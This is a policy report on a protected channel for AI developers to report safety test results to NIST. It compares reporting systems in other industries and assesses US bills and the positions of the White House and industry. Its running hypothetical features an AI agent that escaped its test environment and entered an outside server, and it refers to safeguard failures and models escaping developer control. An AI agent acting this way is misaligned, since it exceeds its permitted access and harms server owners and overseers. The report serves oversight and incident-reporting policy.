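Legal protection may not be enough to sustain reporting, as the government's automated exchange of cyber threat indicators shows. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared by 93%. The 2015 act protected participants throughout that period. Much of the drop in indicators came from the loss of a major contributor, which is a risk for any channel with only a few users.

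Some of the most direct evidence that reporting reduces harm comes from research on compulsory reports to officials who can punish. Wei and Heim describe research on state laws that require companies to report data breaches to attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care when they knew they would have to report breaches. Some of the laws originally exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

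This undermines the claim that enforcement and safety always conflict, but it doesn't prove that punishment works better than protection. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, and a data breach has victims whom the law is meant to warn, while a failed safeguard test may have none.

### What the comparison of nine industries can show

Wei and Heim provide the broadest comparison. They chose nine American industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They drew on earlier research to list seven features by which reporting systems differ, including who receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. They then classified selected systems in each industry and looked for common practices.

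They found from this comparison that one system seldom serves both learning and accountability. The systems designed for learning usually protect the people who report, while those designed for accountability rely on names, deadlines and penalties.

Under the EPA's Audit Policy, companies report their own violations to the same agency that fines them. Thousands of facilities have done so, but in the years that Pfaff and Sanchirico studied, most of the violations they reported concerned paperwork. A system that combines reporting and enforcement in one agency may therefore be possible and still fail to collect the reports that matter most.

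Wei and Heim chose industries with strong reporting systems, so they could not compare these with similar industries that had none. A practice may be common because it works, or because one agency copied another. They also did not weigh the systems' costs against their benefits or cover security incidents, in which an outsider compromises an AI system. Their comparison is useful for designing a channel but not for predicting how many accidents it would prevent.

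| Program | More reports? | Better knowledge? | Fewer accidents? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Many, but mostly about paperwork | Not measured | Fewer toxic releases at facilities with clean records | Companies chose whether to disclose |
| Railroad pilots | Few railroads joined | Better safety culture | Fewer derailments at three sites | Several changes at once |
| Aviation reporting | More than 2 million | Yes, new hazards identified | No formal evaluation as of 2004 | No comparison group |
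| Patient safety organizations | 59% of hospitals took part | Most participants said so | Not measured | Relies on hospitals' opinions |
| Automated cyber-threat sharing | Participation fell by more than half | Not measured | Not measured | Depended on a few large contributors |
| Compulsory breach reports | Not measured | Not measured | Fewer identity-theft complaints | Complaints are not the same as thefts |

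### What transfers to AI developers

The evidence on companies should count for more than the evidence on individuals. A pilot who reports to NASA wants to keep a license and can fill in the form alone. At Developer A, engineers, lawyers and executives would all have a say, and some of them would be thinking about the launch. The EPA's experience with companies suggests that developers will join a channel but report mainly results that would do them little harm.

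A factory that reports a leak is already running, so its report can only shorten the leak or prevent the next one. Developer A can report a weakness before any customer has used the model, so one early report could prevent all the harm. But Developer A may fear that its product will never go on sale if it reports, whereas a factory usually keeps operating. None of the other programs tests how companies behave when a report threatens a launch.

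The AI channel would also cover too few incidents for ordinary accident statistics. Suppose five developers normally have a total of four serious incidents a year, and in the year after the channel opens they have two. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would still produce two or fewer about 24% of the time, assuming the incidents are independent. After three years at the same rates, with 6 incidents instead of 12, the probability would fall to about 5%. By then the developers would have released several new generations of models, and nobody could say what their incident rate would have been without the channel.

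In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues considered developers' incentives when proposing how to report harm from AI systems already in use. They would require reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary. A protected channel alongside the states' brief compulsory notices would divide reporting the same way.

The environmental research also suggests that government testing and voluntary reporting support each other. In the example, a protected report was worthwhile when the chance of discovery was 10%, but not when it was 1%. If NIST's testing center or UK AISI tests a model before release and might find the same weakness, Developer A has more reason to report it first. Cutting the budget for government testing because developers now report would remove part of their reason to report.

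### How to judge the channel

Reports are easy to count, but a rise in their number is hard to interpret. Developers may have become more candid, their models may have become more dangerous, or they may be submitting more benchmark scores because they have learned that NIST likes them. NIST should choose better measures before the channel opens and, where it can, collect a year of earlier data for comparison.

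| Measure | Good sign | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Days from report to planned release | Most reports arrive at least 30 days before | Reports arrive only after release |
| Share of known serious findings that reach NIST | It rises over time | Auditors keep finding failures in developers' logs that NIST never heard about |
| Content | Safeguard failures and stray agents appear regularly | Nearly all reports are benchmark scores |
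| Amount of testing | Developers run as many attempts per model as before | Fewer attempts, shorter logs |
| NIST's response | A useful reply within two weeks, and a retest that confirms the fix | No reply, or the same weakness in the next model |
| Use outside the channel | No enforcement case starts from a report | One such case, even if a court later dismisses it |
| Participation | All major developers take part | A large developer leaves or never joins |

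The second measure needs information from outside the channel. In aviation, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that airlines and others report 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. For AI, an auditor could start with serious weaknesses that outside testers have found, use the developer's logs to check which ones it already knew about, and count how many of those it had reported. If Developer A knew about 10 and reported 6, the rate would be 60%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from 31% to 83%, so the auditor should combine several years or several developers before drawing conclusions.

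The auditor would have to read confidential files at both NIST and the developers. The railroad program offers a model, because the Federal Railroad Administration assigned the program's latest evaluation to Volpe, a research center in the Transportation Department. The auditor should have no enforcement powers and should follow the same confidentiality rules as NIST's staff. It should publish its results for all developers combined and interview engineers, who will know if their company has started testing less.

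NIST should measure learning separately. For each report, it could record whether the report contained anything new to the agency, who received a warning, and what that person changed. If a software maker fixed a flaw because of Developer A's report, that is a benefit even if nobody can prove that the fix prevented an attack. If 50 reports a year lead to no changes, the channel is only storing reports.

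Late reports are probably the most important warning sign. Suppose NIST receives 20 reports in a year, 15 of them in the weeks after a release. The developers are probably waiting until a report can no longer delay a launch, even though the yearly total looks good. Stronger legal protection would not change that, because they are not worried about prosecutors. NIST could instead promise to review any report within a fixed period, such as ten working days, and then say whether it has found a reason for concern. A developer could then include those ten days in its release schedule.

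## Judge whether the arrangement can be adopted

NIST could promise a ten-day review without asking Congress. Most of the protections in the draft clause need a federal statute, but the president, the Attorney General or a state legislature could each provide part of them sooner. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Route | Who must agree | How fast | What it could give Developer A | How easily undone |
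|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency agreement | NIST and the developer, and in practice the commerce secretary | Weeks to months | Confidentiality and limits on NIST's own use | NIST can refuse to renew it |
| Executive order | The president | Weeks | A ban on use by export-control officials, prosecutors and perhaps the FTC | A new order, at any time |
| Justice Department policy | The Attorney General | Weeks to months | No federal charges over an accidental server entry | A new memo, at any time |
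| Rider on a budget or defense bill | Party leaders, the committees concerned and the president | Up to a year | Anything in the draft clause | Another act of Congress, or an expiry date |
| Standalone federal law | The House, usually 60 senators, and the president | Often years | The same | The same |
| State law | One legislature and its governor | Months to more than a year | Limits on that state's attorney general, courts and public records law | Repeal, or a federal law that overrides it |

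Developer A's planned release on February 8 leaves time for an agreement with NIST and perhaps for an executive order. Neither would stop the server's owner from demanding the report in a lawsuit, or California from citing it.

Laws of this kind usually pass as riders on larger bills. Congress passed the 2015 act and CIRCIA inside large spending packages, in December 2015 and March 2022. The patient safety act passed alone, but almost six years after the Institute of Medicine report that called for such protections. A rider gets little public debate, which helps a technical provision. But party leaders tend to drop any rider that threatens the whole package, so a clause that attorneys general or trial lawyers openly oppose might not survive.

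A state could act without waiting for the federal government. California could amend SB 53 to bar its attorney general from using a developer's incident report against that developer, though Florida's attorney general could still use a copy. The White House may oppose even a modest state bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to a state AI office within 15 days. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, but the White House wrote in February that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a state senate seat and plans to reintroduce it.

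### The White House: few new rules, existing law enforced

The administration wants light federal rules and fewer state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws. States whose laws the administration considers "onerous" also lose access to some federal broadband money. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard".

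The accord of September 29 relies on companies to police themselves. The one-page document commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal evaluations, an outside audit firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News. Trump called it "morally binding", but the government cannot enforce it in court, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, ABC News reported.

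The signers are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA reports that they agreed to announce, by December 31, a process for checking that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording nearly describes Developer A's server entry. If Developer A had signed, its new outside auditor would probably write an account of the escape in January, and a committee of the developer's board might discuss it by the end of the month. A plaintiff or a state attorney general could then demand the auditor's account too, because the accord cannot create a legal privilege.

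In October, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said he expects developers to notify the government when problems arise, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors might report to company boards, while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. The task force also plans to work with the Justice Department, the FTC, and perhaps the Securities and Exchange Commission to apply existing criminal and civil law, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*.

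A voluntary channel suits an administration that dislikes new rules, but a use bar would restrict the enforcement that Kupor has in mind. The November talk of liability relief suggests that officials have not settled the question. The task force's 120 days end on February 12, so an executive order on reporting is most likely to come that month. Stan reports that the task force has commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account.

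### The developers

OpenAI's position has moved toward compulsory rules. In its March 2025 submission for the AI Action Plan, it proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government on security. Under its June 2026 blueprint, as Khan explains, CAISSI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and federal law would copy the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override those laws. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

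The blueprint makes evaluation compulsory, but CAISSI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISSI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISSI had the staff to keep up. The blueprint's backstop is lawsuits, since developers would stay liable for severe harm and have no blanket safe harbor.

If CAISSI tested Developer A's model under this scheme and found the weak safeguard, Developer A could still release the model, but the victim of a later attack could try to use the finding in court. That gives Developer A a strong reason to fix whatever CAISSI finds. The company has much less reason to volunteer the server entry, which happened in its own test environment and which CAISSI would probably miss.

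Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government stop a model's release within narrow limits, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

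CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The clause looks like a response to the Fable 5 directive, though Anthropic says the bill follows the framework it published in June. The clause would limit what officials could do with a report of Developer A's 6 safeguard failures, which are far below the threshold. But it would not prevent a fine or a lawsuit, and lawyers would argue over whether an export license requirement counts as a suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill.

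Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to start a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The wider technology industry cares most about uniform rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that the objective was one standard for all 50 states, not "preemption for its own sake" (federal law overriding state law), as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In the public accounts of these proposals, companies ask for relief from state laws and sudden shutdowns, but protection for safety reports hardly comes up. A channel needs someone in industry to lobby for it, and so far nobody seems to have made it a priority.

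### Who would resist

State attorneys general have the most to lose from a use bar. In May 2025, forty of them, from both parties, wrote to Congress opposing a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Since then, California and Florida have sued OpenAI, and fifteen Republican attorneys general have told it to preserve evidence. Many attorneys general would see a federal law that kept them from using a developer's report as another attempt to take away states' authority over AI.

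Consumer and civil liberties groups have mixed interests. At the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the 2015 act, largely because it let companies give the government their customers' personal data. Requiring developers to remove such data would answer that objection. The disclosure bar will be harder to defend while Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the administration's testing framework and CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments of American models.

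Unions have focused on state powers. Liz Shuler, president of the labor federation AFL-CIO, said any attempt to restrict what states can do was "not acceptable", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

The trial lawyers' main lobby, the American Association for Justice, generally fights federal limits on injury lawsuits. It does not appear to have taken a public position on a channel for AI test results. It would probably accept a rule that nobody may sue a developer for sending a report, since that rule takes nothing from injured clients, but it would probably fight the evidentiary privilege. The best reply to its members is that the draft clause makes developers keep their original records, so a plaintiff could still get the log of the 20 attempts.

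### The two parties in Congress

A member's party is a poor guide to how they would vote on liability. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft that would expose developers to negligence claims and to strict-liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft also covers financial and reputational harm. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a right to sue the developers and operators of agents that hack into systems. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has a similar bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Either bill could strengthen the case of the owner whose server Developer A's agent entered.

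Many Democrats also distrust voluntary arrangements of any kind. Senator Adam Schiff of California said in October that there was "just too much profit motive" for companies to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State has written a framework that would require developers to promptly report material incidents, including loss of control over an agent and the failure of a critical safeguard. Both halves of Developer A's findings might qualify as material incidents.

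### The bills in December 2026

The Great American AI Act would do the most for CAISI as a voluntary body. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the draft with Trahan in June. It would write the center into law and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present allocation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Authorization only permits spending, so another committee would still have to provide the money.

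Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills to avoid sending a single bill through as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven of them had cleared the House science committee but none had reached the floor by September 17. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December.

The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on July 23. Trahan has since rewritten it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it as one of three serious frontier bills before Congress, along with Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan House draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluations regime and would let the government block dangerous models.

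| Proposal | Role for NIST, CAISSI or its department | Could the receiving body punish or block? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Writes CAISSI into law for voluntary guidelines and evaluations | No | Split up; no floor vote by mid-September |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (Ross) | Voluntary reporting and tracking of AI flaws | Apparently not | House science committee considered it in June; not law |
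| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Commerce regulator, compulsory incident reports, private verification bodies | Yes | Revised in November; Obernolte has not signed on |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies; CAISSI may limit growth in capabilities | Yes | Discussion draft |
| A different SAFE AI Act (Warner) | NIST leads testing and verification | Unclear | Proposed in a July framework |
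| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Commerce regulator that must approve models before release | Yes | Introduced December 3 |
| Anthropic's draft | Incident reports to the Commerce Department | Only through a judge | Private draft |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | None; the Energy Department tests models | Yes | Not law |

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also mentions a Senate draft on catastrophic risk by Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, but gives no details. If the article is right, the sponsors alone would make the Senate draft worth more attention than most entries in the table.

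The bills with the most momentum would make CAISSI's department a worse recipient for a non-punitive channel. Hashim and colleagues explain that under the House SAFE AI Act, CAISSI could require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow. That would make it an enforcement agency. Developer A would be sending its 6 failures to an office that could slow its next model, and the channel would have to move to another body, such as a research center outside the department. Anyone drafting a channel should therefore define the recipient by what it is barred from doing, rather than name only CAISSI.

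The bill that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, announced in 2025 is a punitive alternative. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join an Energy Department testing program before release. It would have to hand over code, training data and the model's weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day and could not release the model until it complied. If a refusal held up the launch for three days, Developer A could lose $9 million. That is $3 million in fines plus $6 million from the delay, at the earlier example's $2 million a day.

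Compulsory testing doesn't depend on a developer's candor, but the Energy Department could still miss what Developer A's agent did on January 11 unless it knew to ask for the log.

### Protection in return for disclosure

Congress has made this trade before, with identifiable gains for both sides. CIRCIA requires companies to report serious hacks to the government, and in return it protects those reports with a bar on certain uses, an exemption from FOIA and an evidentiary privilege.

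A purely voluntary channel is a weaker offer because developers would get the protections as soon as the law took effect, while the public would get only the reports companies chose to send. A skeptical senator could point out that companies disclosed mostly paperwork violations to the EPA.

The channel would probably have a better chance of adoption as part of a compulsory law. If the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report incidents, their lobbyists will ask for CIRCIA's protections, and Congress could extend those protections to test results reported voluntarily. Developer A would then have to report the server entry if it met the bill's definition of an incident, and could voluntarily report the 6 failures with the same protections. Its lawyers might prefer no duty to report, but that option may not last.

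### Federal rules in return for overriding state law

The larger bargain has been getting worse for industry since 2025. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act later proposed a three-year limit on state laws about how companies build models. In a letter responding to it, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the December panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

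The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a new version in which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive. By December, none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft would still override some.

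Khan warns that under the original bargain, if Congress overrode the state laws before CAISSI had working evaluation methods, neither set of rules would operate for years. The present bills avoid that gap, but they leave Developer A with its three state deadlines and an Illinois report that goes straight to the attorney general.

A use bar that binds states is a small override of state law, because it stops a state such as California from using a particular document. CIRCIA contains one, which Congress passed as part of a spending package. After two years of argument over preemption, the same words in an AI bill would attract far more attention. Supporters can truthfully say that the clause doesn't cancel any state duty and leaves every original record open to subpoena. They should keep it out of any bill that also overrides state safety laws, or it may fail along with that bill.

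### Why the 2015 act is a warning

The 2015 act has lapsed twice, and one committee chair's objection has been enough to block a long renewal, even though the act has supporters in both parties and banks and utilities specifically ask for it. A new law for AI developers would have fewer supporters and more opponents.

The act's troubles also show that an expiry date weakens trust. Developer A cannot plan to use a protection that may end on December 11, a month before it finds its problem. Lawmakers often accept an expiry date to reach a compromise, and one might win over skeptics here. If the statute includes one, it should permanently protect every report sent before that date, as the 2015 act does, and should last long enough for developers to build their procedures around it. Five years is probably too short, given how long companies and agencies took to prepare for CIRCIA.

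The two efforts could help each other. The Great American AI Act draft would have renewed the 2015 act (ABA Banking Journal, *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, 2026). Combining them in one bill would give banks that want the renewal a reason to support the AI provisions, though a fight over AI could also delay the renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who has blocked a long extension, will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take the Senate in January, but he could still slow a bill by objecting on the floor.

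### After the breaches and the elections

The breaches of 2026 made a federal law more likely, but also made it less likely that the law would be generous to developers. The FRONTIER Act arrived in the same week that OpenAI's agents became national news. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times commentary, called it the strongest federal proposal yet. Obernolte and Trahan had published most of the bill's ideas in June, so the breaches did not produce it. But they gave other members of Congress a reason to care, and much of what followed, including the bills on agent hacking, sought to hold developers liable.

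Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The argument over data centers is mostly a local one about land and electricity, so the poll is weaker evidence of voters' views on frontier safety than it first appears.

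Trump can still veto legislation. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need 4 Republican senators to reach the usual 60 votes, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto in a full Congress. A licensing bill like the MONITOR Act probably cannot get enough Republican votes for an override. A narrow reporting law might not need one, because a president who prefers voluntary measures could sign it.

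Democrats may be harder to persuade than Republicans. Many campaigned on oversight, and their agenda includes how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. From January, they can issue the subpoenas that Khanna and Lofgren could not. The draft clause does not bind Congress, so a committee could demand Developer A's report from NIST. Developers should ask for a rule that committees receive protected reports in closed session, because a Democratic majority is unlikely to accept less access.

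The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members, could sponsor the arrangement. It plans to investigate the causes of AI failures as they happen and inform Congress's response. Both tasks would be easier if developers could speak candidly to NIST. The states, however, have moved toward enforcement. Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and several of the new officeholders may want to bring AI cases.

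Little of this can help before this Congress ends on January 3, when bills that have not passed expire. The AI provisions leaders have discussed for this year's defense bill concern chip exports. Next year's defense bill is a better target. The armed services committees usually write it in spring and early summer, so supporters should agree on text by about April 2027.

### Which provisions could pass

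The ranking below is a judgment based on the votes, drafts and public positions above. Congress has not voted on most of these provisions for AI.

| Provision | Prospect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A legal basis and more money for CAISSI | Easiest | Members of both parties have proposed it |
| Job protection for employees who report | Good | A bipartisan bill exists, and Anthropic's draft includes it |
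| Shield against suits over the sending of a report | Fair | No injured person loses a claim |
| No waiver of existing legal privilege | Fair | Banks already have it, and it draws little attention |
| Exemption from FOIA | Fair | Both cyber laws have one, but critics will want published findings in return |
| Use bar on federal agencies | Hard | The FTC is investigating, and the White House wants existing law enforced |
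| Use bar on states | Harder | It revives the fight over preemption |
| Evidentiary privilege | Harder | Trial lawyers will say that it hides evidence from victims |
| Ban on derivative use | Very hard | Prosecutors could lose cases they might otherwise have won |
| Immunity for harm | Hardest | Members of both parties want more liability |

The provisions most likely to be adopted would do little about Developer A's main fears. They would keep the 6 failures out of the newspapers and let an engineer speak without losing her job, but the FTC, California and the server's owner could still use the report. As a rough guess, Congress has a one-in-ten chance of passing a use bar for voluntary AI test results by the end of 2027. The chance would rise if a compulsory reporting bill began to move and developers made protection a condition of their support.

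An executive order is more likely than legislation, because it needs only the president's signature and the task force already has reporting on its agenda. It could bind the export-control officials who have most recently given developers reason to fear them. Supporters in Congress could then copy its wording into a rider on the defense bill. By the time that bill came up, they would know whether any developer had trusted the order enough to report test results under it.
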